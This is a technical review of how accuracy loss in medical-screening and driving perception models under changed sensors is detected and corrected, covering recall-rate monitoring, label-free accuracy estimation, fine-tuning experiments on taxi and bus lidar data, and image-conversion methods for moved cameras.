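The target was for the AI to exceed the first reader by no more than two points. It initially exceeded the reader by 7.5 points at one service and 7 at the other. The new threshold reduced the gap to two points at the first service but left it at more than five at the second.

The area under the curve (AUC), a standard measure of accuracy, was 0.98 on both the old and the new images when scored breast by breast. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen case with cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. If every score rises by the same amount, the order and the AUC stay the same, but many more women cross a fixed threshold. A team that monitored only the AUC would have missed the problem. A new threshold can correct this kind of shift without changing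 the weights. Kelly and colleagues expect that larger changes in how machines produce images may require retraining.

The team attributes the shift to several causes, including newer machines, a different mix of cases and human readers who had become less likely to recall women. The images used to set the threshold were eight years older than the new ones. Recall rates also varied a lot from week to week, which makes a gradual change hard to spot. The team estimates that testing whether the AI works as well as human readers for a particular group of women would require 10,000 to 15,000 examinations from that group. At the study's pace of about 9,300 cases in eight weeks, collecting 10,000 from a group that makes up 5 percent of the women would take more than three years.

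### Comparing new images with old ones

Since labels are slow, teams also monitor quantities that need none. The most direct approach is to check whether the inputs have changed. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tried this on stored chest X-rays at two NHS trusts, using a platform from Newton's Tree, a company that employs some of the team. A separate network converted each image into a list of numbers, which the software condensed into 27 uncorrelated components. After scaling each component *z* to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, it computed

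*T*² = *z*<sub>1</sub>² + *z*<sub>2</sub>² + … + *z*<sub>27</sub>²

The average image scores about 27. At the one trust with usable data, the software flagged the 78 of 898 images that scored above 53.3. According to Luis and colleagues, 90 percent of the flagged images had real quality problems, such as a badly positioned patient.

The method found odd individual images, but this version could not have detected a change that affected all images alike, because the averages and the cut-off both came from the batch under test. The team set the cut-off so that slightly under a tenth of any batch would exceed it. To catch an upgrade like the one in Grampian, the software would have to compare new images with a fixed set from before the change. Even then, a statistical difference would not show whether accuracy had fallen. Some visible changes are harmless to the model, and a change in labelling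 rules can make its output wrong while the images stay the same.

### A steady recall rate can hide missed cancers

A second approach is to watch how often the model reports each finding. Luis and colleagues used a chart that adds up small deviations and raises an alarm when the total crosses a limit. The software uses a baseline period to estimate the probability *p* that the model will report a given finding for a patient of that age and sex. To test whether the odds have doubled, each positive output adds ln(2/(1 + *p*)) to the total and each negative output subtracts ln(1 + *p*). If *p* is 0.05, a positive adds 0.64 and a negative subtracts 0.05. Five positives in a hundred X-rays, the expected number, lower the total by 1.4, while ten raise it by 2.1.

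At the one trust with data for these checks, the rates were stable for most findings. The charts signalled a change for three findings from one AI product and one from another, but without labels the team could not tell whether accuracy had changed. Each chart had about a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, and there were many charts, so some signals may be due to chance. The second trust's data were lost because the platform kept them for only 30 days.

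Such charts would have caught the jump in Grampian, but they miss any failure that leaves the rate unchanged. Suppose 10,000 women attend screening, 80 of them have cancer, and a machine upgrade makes some tumours harder for the AI to recognise and makes some healthy tissue look suspicious.

| | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 500 | 500 |
| Of these, with cancer | 72 | 56 |
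| Of these, without cancer | 428 | 444 |
| Recall rate | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Share of cancers found | 90% | 70% |

The AI now misses 24 cancers instead of 8, yet the recall rate is the same. There are so many healthy women that a rise in their recall rate from 4.3 to 4.5 percent offsets the lost detections. Follow-up tests would show that fewer of the recalled women had cancer, but counts of this size vary by chance. The difference between two such counts has a standard deviation of about 11, so a drop of 16 would not be strong evidence of a fault. A pedestrian detector can fail in the same way if it misses more people but also mistakes more signposts for people. The number of pedestrians it reports per kilometre stays level, and no follow-up test reveals the mistake.

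### Checking one sensor against another

A car with several sensors can check their outputs against each other. If a new lens causes the camera model to place a pedestrian 40 metres away while the lidar returns a cluster of points at 20, at least one of them is wrong. Some disagreement is normal, since a lidar may return few or no points from a distant person whom the camera shows clearly, so the useful signal is a rise in the rate of disagreement. The check can expose a fault in one sensor or its calibration, but it misses objects that both sensors miss, such as a child hidden behind a parked car. It also requires a separate output for each sensor, and a network that merges the two sensors' features, as BEVFusion does, produces only one set of boxes. Figures for how often this check catches a real loss of accuracy are hard to find.

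In screening, the human reader serves as the second sensor. The Google team compared the AI's recall rate with that of the first reader, who examined the same women. The comparison is weaker if readers see the AI's output and come to rely on it. At one of Luis and colleagues' two trusts, four doctors accepted about 70 percent of the AI's results at the start and, according to the fitted trend, just over 80 percent by the tenth session. Without true labels, the team could not tell whether the doctors had learned to trust the AI appropriately or had become less critical.

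### Estimating accuracy without labels

Other methods try to estimate the accuracy itself. The simplest uses the model's average confidence as the estimate, so an average of 0.9 gives an estimated accuracy of 90 percent. This works only if confidence matches the true success rate, and a shift tends to break that match. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on radar detectors that pick out targets against reflections from the sea. When conditions changed, the estimated error rate was off by 32 percentage points on average, and it was usually too low when the detector was doing badly.

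Correcting the confidence scores on labelled data from before the shift makes accuracy estimates based on them more reliable. Li and colleagues corrected the scores separately for each class and combined several kinds of score. Across three classification tasks, their estimates of overall accuracy were off by about 3 points on average. The error was about 16 points for sensitivity, the share of real cases that the model finds, which is the most important measure in screening. When one class is rare, overall accuracy depends mainly on the common class, so a good estimate of it gives little information about missed cases.

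*Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (Yoo, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate an object detector's accuracy from the many overlapping candidate boxes that the detector produces before it discards duplicates. Several confident candidates around one final box suggest a real object, while a cluster of low-confidence candidates suggests a mistake. The team fitted a formula that converts these patterns into mAP, using labelled images with added blur, noise, fog and other disturbances, and tested it on datasets left out of the fitting. The typical error was 4.6 mAP points for vehicles and 3.6 for pedestrians, compared with 9.3 and 6.0 for estimates based on average confidence. That is accurate enough to reveal a collapse but not a loss of three points. The detectors do not estimate distance, so the tests do not show whether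 the method would detect the problem if a new lens made every distance wrong.

Zang and colleagues' own method compares the detector's outputs with the class proportions in the training labels. If 20 percent of the training examples contained a target and the detector now reports one in 50 percent of cases, at least 30 percent of its outputs must be wrong, provided that targets are still as common as before. Two versions of the method, which use the full output probabilities, were off by about 4 and 2 points on the two-class radar task and by 10 and 6 points on the five-class version. Assuming that targets stay equally common is a strong assumption for a car, which may pass from an empty road to a crowded market within a minute. As Zang and colleagues acknowledge, the method can also miss errors that leave the class proportions unchanged, such as those in the screening example above.

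Another option is to train a second model and count how often the two disagree. This reveals errors that only one of them makes. But two networks with the same design and training data tend to share errors, and Zang and colleagues warn that the estimated error rate is then too low. After a change of lens, for example, both could make the same mistake of placing the pedestrian at 40 metres. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) tries to reduce this problem by using a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data by someone else. The method blends that model's outputs with those of the model under test, then measures how well the tested model's outputs agree with the blend. Its estimates were better than those of earlier methods on a range of datasets.

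*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that estimators commonly assume the right answer for a given input stays the same. A new lens breaks that assumption, so the old labelled data give the wrong distances. Measuring accuracy on a modest set of new labels avoids the assumption. If a team labels 400 pedestrians in separate scenes recorded with the new camera and the detector finds 90 percent of them, the margin of error is about three percentage points. But collecting 400 cases in breast screening would take about 50,000 examinations, because only roughly 8 women in 1,000 have a cancer that screening can find.

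## How far does fine-tuning on data from the new sensors restore accuracy?

A team can use labelled data from a new sensor setup to fine-tune a model, as well as to measure how much accuracy it has lost. In the most direct test of this, a team moved a lidar detector from a taxi to a bus. Training on a tenth of the bus's data gave about three quarters of the improvement that training on all of it gave. But most of that improvement came from one class of object, and pedestrian detection did not improve at all.

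### Two vehicles, one set of labelling rules

Tanaka and colleagues at TIER IV, a Japanese company that develops self-driving software, ran the test. Their RoboTaxi has a 128-beam lidar on the roof and several 16-beam units around the body to cover blind spots. Their RoboBus has several 40-beam lidars and several 64-beam short-range ones. Each vehicle's software merges the points from all its lidars into one cloud.

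The team recorded about 21,000 frames with RoboTaxi and 13,000 with RoboBus, all in the same part of Japan, and labelled cars, trucks, buses, bicycles and pedestrians by the same rules. This avoids the differences in country and labelling that complicate comparisons between public datasets. But the recordings are not matched frame by frame, so the traffic may still differ between the two sets.

The detector is CenterPoint, which finds objects by their centres, as BEVFusion does. This version uses the PointPillars encoder, which divides the ground into squares 32 centimetres wide. It processes one lidar sweep at a time and looks for objects up to 120 metres away.

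### How much new data does it take?

The table gives results on RoboBus data. The last column is the average over the four classes other than buses, calculated from the published class scores.

| Training | mAP | Buses | Pedestrians | Average without buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTaxi data only | 53.1 | 36.4 | 65.0 | 57.2 |
| Then fine-tuned on 10% of RoboBus data | 61.8 | 70.9 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
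| Then fine-tuned on 20% | 62.9 | 74.4 | 65.1 | 60.1 |
| Then fine-tuned on 50% | 63.4 | 78.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 |
| Then fine-tuned on 100% | 64.6 | 82.1 | 64.6 | 60.2 |
| Joint training on both datasets | 64.5 | 86.6 | 63.9 | 58.9 |
| Joint training, then all parts fine-tuned on RoboBus | 65.1 | 87.9 | 61.9 | 59.5 |
| Joint training, then only backbone and neck fine-tuned on RoboBus | 65.6 | 89.5 | 62.6 | 59.6 |

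A detector trained from scratch on the RoboBus data alone scored 62.0. The taxi model nearly matched that score after fine-tuning on a tenth of the data (at most about 1,300 frames) and beat it by 2.6 points after fine-tuning on all of it. Starting from the taxi model therefore saved a great deal of labelling. The 62.0 is also a better baseline for measuring the original loss than the taxi model's 58.6 on its own vehicle, because it reflects what a detector can learn from RoboBus data. Before fine-tuning, the taxi model fell 8.9 points short of 62.0 on RoboBus, compared with 5.5 points short of 58.6.

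Fine-tuning on RoboBus data alone scored 64.6, about the same as joint training at 64.5, so a team that no longer has its old recordings can still adapt its model to a new vehicle.

Tanaka and colleagues do not report how they chose the 10 percent. If they picked frames from across all the drives, those 1,300 frames would cover more streets and weather than 1,300 frames from a new vehicle's first few days on the road, so another team's first tenth might help less. They also did not try mixing a small share of bus data with all the taxi data, which many teams could do cheaply. In *Understanding Cross-Sensor Feature Variations for Generalizable 3D Perception*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained detectors that combine radar and cameras this way, adding 10, 20 or 30 percent of the new dataset's labels to the full old training set. Their method, which varies the look of the old images during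 training, still improved accuracy at those shares.

Buses account for nearly four fifths of the improvement on RoboBus. The average covers five classes, so the rise from 36.4 to 82.1 for buses adds 9.1 of the 11.5 points. Without buses, full fine-tuning raises the average by only three points, and most of that gain comes from the first tenth of the data. On this four-class average, plain fine-tuning of the taxi model does slightly better than the two-stage method the study recommends (last row).

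Part of the gain for buses may come mostly from extra examples of buses rather than from the new sensors. The taxi model scored only 49.7 for buses on RoboTaxi's own data, and adding the RoboBus recordings to its training raised that to 66.4. If the RoboTaxi recordings contain too few buses, more pictures of buses from the old vehicle would also have closed some of the gap.

### Which parts of the detector should change?

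The team got its best overall score by training jointly on both datasets, then fine-tuning on one vehicle's data with the encoder and head frozen. They reasoned that the head could stay fixed because both vehicles share the same labelling rules and look for the same kinds of object. They froze the encoder because both vehicles use mechanical lidars and merge the points into one cloud. The difference in sensor placement should mainly affect the backbone and neck. Their case for freezing the encoder is weaker than their case for freezing the head, since the vehicles' lidars have quite different beam counts.

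They then retrained different combinations of parts, always starting from the jointly trained model. These are the mAP scores on each vehicle after fine-tuning on that vehicle's data:

| Parts retrained | RoboTaxi | RoboBus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 64.5 |
| Head | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| Backbone | 64.0 | 65.4 |
| Encoder and backbone | 64.6 | 65.3 |
| Encoder, backbone and neck | 64.3 | 64.8 |
| Backbone and neck | 64.7 | 65.6 |
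| Backbone, neck and head | 64.2 | 65.2 |
| All four | 64.1 | 65.1 |

Every combination that included the backbone improved mAP on both vehicles, while retraining the head alone did not help on either. The evidence for freezing the encoder and head is weaker. Retraining the backbone and neck scored highest on both vehicles, but it beat retraining everything by only 0.6 and 0.5 points, and the study reports no repeated runs. Scores differ slightly each time the same network is trained because training involves random choices. In *MotionSync* (2026), a study of automatic labelling, repeated runs on Waymo data varied by about 0.3 points in either direction. *MotionSync* used a different detector and metric, but a gap of half a point between two single runs could well be partly chance.

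For further support, the team measured how much the weights in each part differed between models, relative to their original size. The neck differed most between the taxi and bus models, but the encoder, which the team had decided to freeze, differed most between the jointly trained model and each single-vehicle model. The team attributes this to the encoder's small size. These distances are weak evidence because a large change in some weights can leave the output almost unchanged.

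### Earlier work on choosing layers

In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) found that the best part of an image classifier to retrain depends on what has changed. They fine-tuned one block at a time on small new datasets. The first block worked best when the images themselves had changed, for example through added noise. A middle block worked best when the classes contained new kinds of object, such as different vegetables, and the last layer worked best when the link between features and labels had changed. In a test on medical images from different hospitals, where lighting varies, accuracy on new images was 86.2 percent without fine-tuning, 92.3 percent after retraining all the weights, and 95.6 percent after retraining only the first layer.

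According to Lee and colleagues, retraining the whole network on a few examples can overwrite layers that were already right. Consistent with this, the advantage of retraining only the first block on their noisy images shrank as the amount of new data grew. Freezing layers should therefore help a team with 13,000 frames less than a team with a few hundred.

The middle of the detector, its backbone and neck, may have mattered most here because only those parts can combine information from many pillars. The PointPillars encoder processes each pillar separately. Moving a lidar from the roof to the corners of a bus changes which sides of an object receive points and where the gaps fall, and those patterns extend over many pillars. Retraining the encoder first might also make sense, since a new sensor changes the input. Tanaka and colleagues never retrained the encoder by itself, so their results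 don't rule this out.

A team could also use a measurement to choose which layers to retrain. Lee and colleagues tried picking those where the loss had the largest gradients relative to the weights, meaning that the error was most sensitive to changes there. This worked better than retraining every layer, but no better than the best choice made by hand. In *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule*, Pasichnyk (2026) tested a similar rule more strictly on a small image classifier divided into seven groups of layers. Pasichnyk used the rule to choose three groups to retrain to correct the classifier's mistakes, then tried all 35 possible sets of three. The rule's choice ranked 11th, and a random choice would do at least that well 31 percent of the time. An earlier version of the paper had presented the rule as a success. The rule was somewhat useful for identifying groups to avoid, because retraining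 the lowest-ranked groups introduced up to 20 more errors than it corrected.

This was a classifier of small photographs, so the result is weak evidence about lidar detectors, but the same method of checking is easy to apply to them. CenterPoint's four parts allow only 15 combinations, and TIER IV tried seven of them. A team that cares about which combination it uses can run all 15, several times each.

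### Losses behind the average

The last stage of training, which fine-tuned the backbone and neck of the jointly trained model, raised mAP on both vehicles but lowered the scores for some classes. On RoboBus, the pedestrian score fell from 63.9 to 62.6. On RoboTaxi, the truck score fell from 53.3 to 50.4, but gains of 6.5 points for bicycles and 3.6 for buses outweighed this in the average.

These losses recur across the layer experiments. On RoboBus, fine-tuning any of the seven combinations of parts lowered the pedestrian score, to between 61.9 and 62.6. On RoboTaxi, fine-tuning any of the six combinations that included the backbone lowered the truck score to between 50.0 and 50.7. But all of these runs started from the same jointly trained model, so if its scores for those two classes were high by luck, every later run would look like a loss.

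Another concern is that, on both vehicles, the method with the highest mAP did not have the best score for pedestrians, the people most at risk. On RoboBus, the taxi model scored 65.0 for pedestrians before it had seen any RoboBus data, 2.4 points higher than the final, recommended model. On RoboTaxi, training on that vehicle's data alone gave a pedestrian score of 67.6, compared with 65.5 for joint training and 65.0 for the recommended method. A team that chose its model by mAP would not have noticed these lower pedestrian scores.

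Tanaka and colleagues also don't measure how much accuracy the model fine-tuned for RoboBus loses on RoboTaxi data, because they test it only on RoboBus data. They say their approach improves accuracy on both vehicles, but they tuned a separate model for each vehicle and tested it on that vehicle's data. Running the RoboBus model on the existing RoboTaxi test data would have measured the loss without any new labels.

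A lower score on the other vehicle could matter even to a company that gives each vehicle type its own model. The 21,000 taxi frames probably contain situations that are rare or absent in the 13,000 bus frames. If fine-tuning on bus data weakens the model's response to those situations, the bus's own test data may not reveal it. Fine-tuning can cause catastrophic forgetting, a large loss of earlier abilities, and these results don't rule out a smaller loss of the same kind.

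### Training on labels from another model

Labelling is the main expense, so the team also tried pseudo-labels, which are produced by a model instead of a person. A larger detector, too slow to run in a vehicle, labelled the RoboBus data, and the team fine-tuned the taxi model on those labels. The taxi model's mAP fell from 53.1 to 52.0. Its score for buses rose from 36.4 to 40.5, but its scores fell from 46.9 to 42.6 for bicycles and from 65.0 to 58.6 for pedestrians. Freezing the encoder and head raised mAP only to 52.3, with pedestrians at 58.2. Tanaka and colleagues suspect that the larger detector labelled small objects poorly, but they don't report how accurate its labels were.

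In *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer*, a group in Munich took four detectors trained on data from cars and adapted them to sensors on a bicycle, using 941 automatically labelled frames. CenterPoint's mAP rose from 48.4 to 71.8, and its pedestrian score rose from 27.9 to 59.7. All four detectors were more accurate than the labels they were trained on, which scored 63.9 mAP. This can happen when the mistakes in the labels are scattered, because the network then learns the more common, correct pattern.

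Two differences may explain why the outcomes diverged. The RoboTaxi model already detected pedestrians fairly well, so poor labels could do more harm. This can't be the whole explanation, because one of the Munich detectors, VoxelNeXt, and the labels it was trained on both started at about 52 on pedestrians, and the detector still reached 70.5. The Munich labels were probably also better, because the group combined several detectors trained on different car datasets and linked their detections over time, whereas TIER IV used one detector on single sweeps.

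The Munich results have weaknesses too. The test set contains only 86 frames, from three rides of 15 seconds each. A person labelled it by correcting the automatic boxes instead of drawing new ones, so any mistakes the person missed would favour detectors trained on the same kind of label.

Combining some human labels with automatic ones is safer than using automatic labels alone. *MotionSync* trained a detector on a quarter of the human labels for the Waymo dataset, plus automatic labels, and it reached 96.9 percent of the mAP it achieved with all the human labels. With a tenth of the human labels, correcting the automatic ones with information from later frames added 3.3 points. The sensors did not change in that study, so the same mix may work less well on a new vehicle. It would be sensible to check automatic labels against a few hundred hand-labelled objects of each class before using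 them, since TIER IV's automatic labels lowered accuracy for pedestrians and bicycles while raising it for buses. These results come from single rounds of training in the lab. Self-training during operation carries further risks, because a model's own mistakes can feed back into its next update.

### One shared model or one for each vehicle?

Joint training can produce a less accurate model than training on each dataset alone. Tanaka and colleagues cite an earlier attempt, MDT3D, to train CenterPoint on several public datasets at once. Compared with separate training, CenterPoint's score fell from 40.2 to 6.4 on Waymo and from 60.2 to 38.2 on ONCE, a Chinese dataset. Those datasets differ in country and labelling rules as well as sensors. TIER IV's joint training, which used the same labelling rules and region for both vehicles, raised the score from 58.6 to 63.3 on RoboTaxi and from 62.0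 to 64.5 on RoboBus. Consistent labels probably explain much of the difference, so a company that plans to share a model across vehicles should standardise its labelling first.

Tuning this shared model for each vehicle then added 1.4 points on RoboTaxi and 1.1 on RoboBus. Newer results from the company are similar on average and better for pedestrians. *feat(BEVFusion): release BEVFusion 2.6.x* (KSeangTan, 2026) compared a shared lidar-only detector with a version tuned for two vehicle types. The tuned version scored 2.0 points higher on one and 1.4 higher on the other, and all five classes improved on both. On the first, the pedestrian score rose from 76.7 to 80.4. The company again did not publish the tuned model's score on taxi data.

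TIER IV's *Release note for old version* reports an earlier, more mixed result. Tuning for one vehicle type raised mAP from 72.3 to 72.9 but lowered the bicycle score from 75.0 to 71.6. The drop may be noise, because the test data contained only 223 labelled bicycles and a small change to the shared model's input features had already moved that score by six points. Adding the strength of each lidar reflection to the tuned model's input raised mAP to 74.6 and the bicycle score to 77.4, a bigger improvement than the tuning had produced.

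Replacing the detector can also improve accuracy more than tuning it. Tanaka, Thapa and colleagues (2025) tested several detectors on the same taxi and bus data in *AWML*, which describes TIER IV's training software. PillarNeSt, a relative of CenterPoint with a different backbone, scored 68.6 on RoboBus without any tuning for that vehicle, while CenterPoint scored 64.5 before tuning and at most 65.6 after it. PillarNeSt's pedestrian score was 69.3, compared with 63.9 for CenterPoint. It took 38.5 milliseconds per frame on the team's test hardware, about six more than CenterPoint. A company with an old detector may therefore gain more by replacing it than by maintaining a tuned copy for every vehicle.

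Separate models also create work with every update. In the process that Tanaka and colleagues describe in *AWML*, engineers retrain the shared model every few months and then always build each vehicle's new model from it, rather than from the vehicle's previous model. This keeps the vehicles' models from drifting further apart with each round, but it means the new model is not a small revision of the one in service.

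After finding the best settings with the usual split between training and test data, engineers can train the release version on all the labelled data, including the test set, because labelled frames are scarce. No labelled data then remain to test the weights that go into the vehicle, so the published score belongs to a slightly different model. Keeping at least a small test set out of the final training would be safer, especially for pedestrians and other classes where tuning has sometimes reduced accuracy.

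A company with a few vehicle types and fixed sensors can reasonably use a shared model with a tuned version for each type, provided that the tuned version beats the shared one on the most important classes as well as on average. If there are many sensor configurations, or they change often, the expense of labelling and testing soon outweighs a gain of one or two points of mAP. A shared model is then more attractive, but it is reliable only on configurations similar to those in its training data. TIER IV warns users of one of its published models that accuracy may drop on a different lidar or camera setup without fine-tuning. *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026), a research competition, addressed this problem by asking for lidar detectors that cope with unfamiliar sensor positions without being retuned for each one. Some of the lost accuracy can also be recovered without further training. In *Beyond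 the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) used calibration data to raise a camera detector's mAP for vehicles on a new five-camera rig from 0.041 to 0.420, on a scale from 0 to 1, without new labels or changes to the weights.

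## Can retraining be reduced by a more tolerant design or by converting old data?

A company that regularly launches new vehicle types has good reason to avoid recording, labelling and retraining for each one. It could choose a detector that tolerates moved cameras, or convert its old recordings to look as if the new vehicle had made them. Conversion still requires training a model, but it saves most of the recording and labelling. The company could also keep the trained weights and correct the input data.

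### Six detectors seen from two heights

*Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*, from a team led by Mercedes-Benz, compares six camera-based detectors on CamShift, a dataset the team created in the CARLA simulator. The simulated vehicle carries two sets of six cameras, all with the same lenses, that film every scene at the same moment. One set is positioned as on an SUV. The other is positioned as on a subcompact car, with the cameras 50 centimetres lower, the front and rear ones 90 centimetres closer together, and the left and right ones 20 centimetres closer together. The team used 700 scenes for training and 150 scenes from other simulated towns for testing.

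The table gives mAP on the subcompact's images. BEVFormer-S is a version of BEVFormer that ignores earlier frames.

| Detector | How it represents the scene | Trained on subcompact images | Trained on SUV images | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-S | Fixed grid, backward projection | 56.6 | 48.8 | 7.8 |
| BEVFormer | Fixed grid, backward projection | 61.1 | 50.8 | 10.3 |
| BEVDet | Fixed grid, forward projection | 41.9 | 29.4 | 12.5 |
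| DETR3D | Object queries, backward projection | 46.1 | 29.7 | 16.4 |
| PETR | Object queries, position codes | 43.6 | 14.9 | 28.7 |
| StreamPETR | Object queries, position codes | 52.7 | 17.3 | 35.4 |

The average loss is 18.5 points when moving from SUV to subcompact, and 19.6 when the opposite move is included. BEVFormer kept 83 percent of its score and StreamPETR only 33 percent. StreamPETR's average error in locating the objects it detected doubled from 0.61 to 1.22 metres, while BEVFormer's grew from 0.45 to 0.61.

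### Why a fixed grid tolerates the change

BEVFormer divides the ground around the vehicle into a grid whose cells never move. To fill the cell 20 metres ahead, it goes through these steps:

1. The software picks points at several heights above the cell.
2. It uses the calibration data to calculate which pixel shows each point.
3. The network reads the image features around those pixels.
4. It updates the cell with what it has read.

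This is called backward projection because it goes from a place in the world back to the image. In the earlier example, lowering the camera by half a metre moved the tyres of a car 20 metres ahead from 75 to 50 pixels below the horizon. Given the new calibration, the software reads 25 pixels higher up, and the tyres' features still reach the right cell.

BEVDet projects features from the image into the world, placing them at the distance its network estimates. With the lower camera, it may place them 10 metres too far away.

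Backward projection only partly removes the problem. All the cells along one line of sight sample nearly the same pixels, so the network must still infer which cell contains the car. It may rely partly on cues that hold only for the old camera height, which could explain why BEVFormer still lost ten points.

The other three detectors use object queries. A query is a list of numbers that represents one possible object and includes a rough position. The network refines the query in several layers, each of which reads image features and may shift the position, whereas a grid cell's position is fixed. The network learned these shifts from the old viewpoint, so when the cameras have moved, a layer can shift the query the wrong way and leave the next layer with a worse starting position.

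DETR3D uses calibration to look up the right pixels for each query. PETR instead attaches 3D position codes to the image features and learns to match queries to those codes. Its training includes only the codes that six fixed cameras produce, so moving the cameras produces unfamiliar ones. StreamPETR also passes queries from one frame to the next, so a misplaced query may cause further errors in later frames.

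The team presents its explanation of BEVFormer's tolerance as an assumption and did not test it by changing one component at a time. PETR, StreamPETR and BEVDet also received smaller images than the other three models. The cleanest comparison is between DETR3D and BEVFormer-S, which both use backward projection on full-size images from a single moment. BEVFormer-S, which has the grid, lost less than half as much accuracy as DETR3D.

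BEVFormer's tolerance has been shown only for moved cameras with the same lenses. *CoIn3D* reports that a small BEVFormer trained on nuScenes scored 0.149 mAP on the Lyft driving dataset and 0.054 on Waymo, on a scale from 0 to 1. These datasets differ in more than their cameras, but scores this low make it unsafe to rely on the design alone when the whole rig changes. Bader and colleagues could have isolated the effect of the lenses with their 14 rigs, but they did not test BEVFormer.

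### Redrawing old recordings from a new viewpoint

The Mercedes-Benz team also converted its SUV recordings into subcompact ones. For each scene, it trained a neural radiance field, a network that stores the colour and density of every point in space. To draw a pixel, the software follows the line of sight through the scene and adds up the colours along it. This works even for positions that no camera occupied. The software models moving cars and people separately from the background and tracks them using their labelled boxes.

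As a quality check, the pipeline first redraws the original images and compares them with the real ones. If the two sets match closely enough, it draws the scene from the subcompact's camera positions. The team can then train a detector on the new images with the old box labels, because the objects have not moved. Fitting one scene took about an hour and a half, so 700 scenes would need roughly 1,000 hours of computing, although many can run in parallel.

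StreamPETR improved most, from 17.3 to 44.8 mAP on the subcompact's images, and its location error fell to 0.63 metres, almost the same as after training on real subcompact images. Across the six detectors, the average loss shrank from 18.5 points to 7.8. BEVDet barely improved, from 29.4 to 29.5 mAP.

Another experiment helps explain the difference. The team trained the detectors on images redrawn from the original SUV position and tested them on ordinary SUV images. The viewpoint stayed the same, so any loss came from the redrawing.

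| Detector | Gain on the subcompact from redrawn training images | Loss from redrawing when the viewpoint stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| StreamPETR | 27.5 | 4.5 |
| PETR | 20.2 | 5.6 |
| DETR3D | 13.4 | 3.9 |
| BEVFormer-S | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| BEVFormer | 1.3 | 4.9 |
| BEVDet | 0.1 | 19.6 |

Redrawing adds artefacts and removes fine detail, which lowered most detectors' scores by four to six points and BEVDet's by 19.6. BEVDet scored 38.3 when both the training and test images were redrawn, so it could learn from such images, but much of what it learned did not transfer to ordinary ones. The conversion seems to have replaced one mismatch with another. It did help BEVDet estimate distance, reducing its location error on the subcompact from 1.05 to 0.77 metres. It is unclear why BEVDet is so sensitive to the redrawing.

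For BEVFormer, artefacts from the conversion offset most of its benefit. But even without conversion, BEVFormer scored 50.8 on the subcompact, six points more than StreamPETR with conversion. A team still free to choose its detector would therefore have gained more here by choosing BEVFormer over StreamPETR than by converting the data.

These results may overstate how well the method works, because the original images came from a simulator. The team leaves real recordings, bad weather and fisheye lenses to future work. Image quality also falls as the camera position changes. In a sample of scenes, the mean squared pixel error was about twice as large from the subcompact's position as from the SUV's. The study does not compare the pipeline with fine-tuning on a small set of genuine subcompact images. TIER IV's results with a tenth of its bus data suggest that such fine-tuning could be a strong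 competitor, at least in the average score.

### One set of virtual cameras for every vehicle

A different approach is to convert images during driving as well as in training. *UniDrive* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a standard rig of virtual cameras and converts every real image into the view from that rig, so the detector always receives images with the same geometry. If the conversion is good enough, a new vehicle needs only its calibration data.

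To fill a pixel in a virtual image, the software needs the distance to the object at that pixel but has no measurement of it. It therefore assumes that the road is flat and calculates where the pixel's line of sight meets the ground. If that point is closer than a set limit, the software uses it. Otherwise, it assumes that the object lies on a curved surface at the limit. It then finds the assumed point in the real cameras' images and copies the colour, blending the images where several cameras show the point.

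The assumption works for road markings but distorts anything upright. Suppose the virtual camera is 1.5 metres high, the real one is 1.0 metre high, and a pedestrian stands 10 metres away. The virtual camera's line of sight through a point 75 centimetres up the pedestrian's body meets the ground 20 metres away. If that is within the limit, the software uses the pixel where that patch of road should appear in the real image. But the pedestrian blocks the real camera's view of the patch, so the pixel shows a point 50 centimetres up the body. The virtual image shows that point at 75 centimetres, and the pedestrian's lower body looks stretched by half.

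Despite such distortions, the gains in CARLA were large. Li and colleagues trained a camera-only BEVFusion on a rig like that of nuScenes, with five 70-degree lenses and one 110-degree lens, and tested it on others:

| Test rig | mAP without virtual cameras | mAP with virtual cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Same rig as in training | 63.9 | 68.8 |
| Four 95-degree cameras | 4.9 | 60.1 |
| Six 60-degree cameras | 9.2 | 63.1 |
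| Eight 50-degree cameras | 0.5 | 58.9 |

The conversion sometimes lowered accuracy when a detector was tested on the same rig it was trained on. Accuracy fell from 69.3 to 64.6 on a rig with six 60-degree cameras, and from 69.1 to 63.1 on one of the two rigs with 80-degree lenses. A company whose vehicles mostly share one rig could lose more accuracy on those vehicles than it gains on the others.

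The method also searches for the virtual rig that causes the least distortion across all the real rigs it has to serve. Placing the virtual cameras by intuition, in the middle of the roof, helped too, but it worked well for some rigs and poorly for others. Adding a vehicle later could therefore require a new search and a newly trained detector. Li and colleagues tested only one detector, and only in simulation.

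### Telling the network which camera took the picture

*CoIn3D* (2026) criticises this kind of image conversion because it reduces resolution and distorts the scene's 3D structure. Its method leaves the images unchanged and gives the network the camera's geometry as extra input. For every part of the image, this input includes the focal length, the position and direction of the line of sight, the distance at which it would meet flat ground, and how quickly that distance grows from one row of pixels to the next. The method also divides the image features by the square of the focal length, because doubling the focal length makes an object cover four times as many pixels.

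The network also trains on images rendered from randomly chosen camera positions. The renderer builds these images from coloured 3D points, using lidar recordings and labelled boxes. It needs no training for each scene and can produce about 450 images a second.

In tests on real recordings, BEVDepth trained on nuScenes scored 0.040 mAP on Waymo without the method and 0.381 with it. BEVDepth trained on Waymo scored 0.552, so the method closed about two thirds of the gap without any Waymo data. It also raised BEVFormer's score from 0.054 to 0.249 and PETR's from 0.048 to 0.200. The tests merged all vehicles into a single class and left out pedestrians and cyclists, so the results may not hold for them.

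Leaving out parts of the method changed the BEVDepth result as follows:

| Training on nuScenes, test on Waymo | mAP |
|---|---|
| Extra camera positions only | 0.041 |
| Camera geometry only | 0.215 |
| Both | 0.381 |

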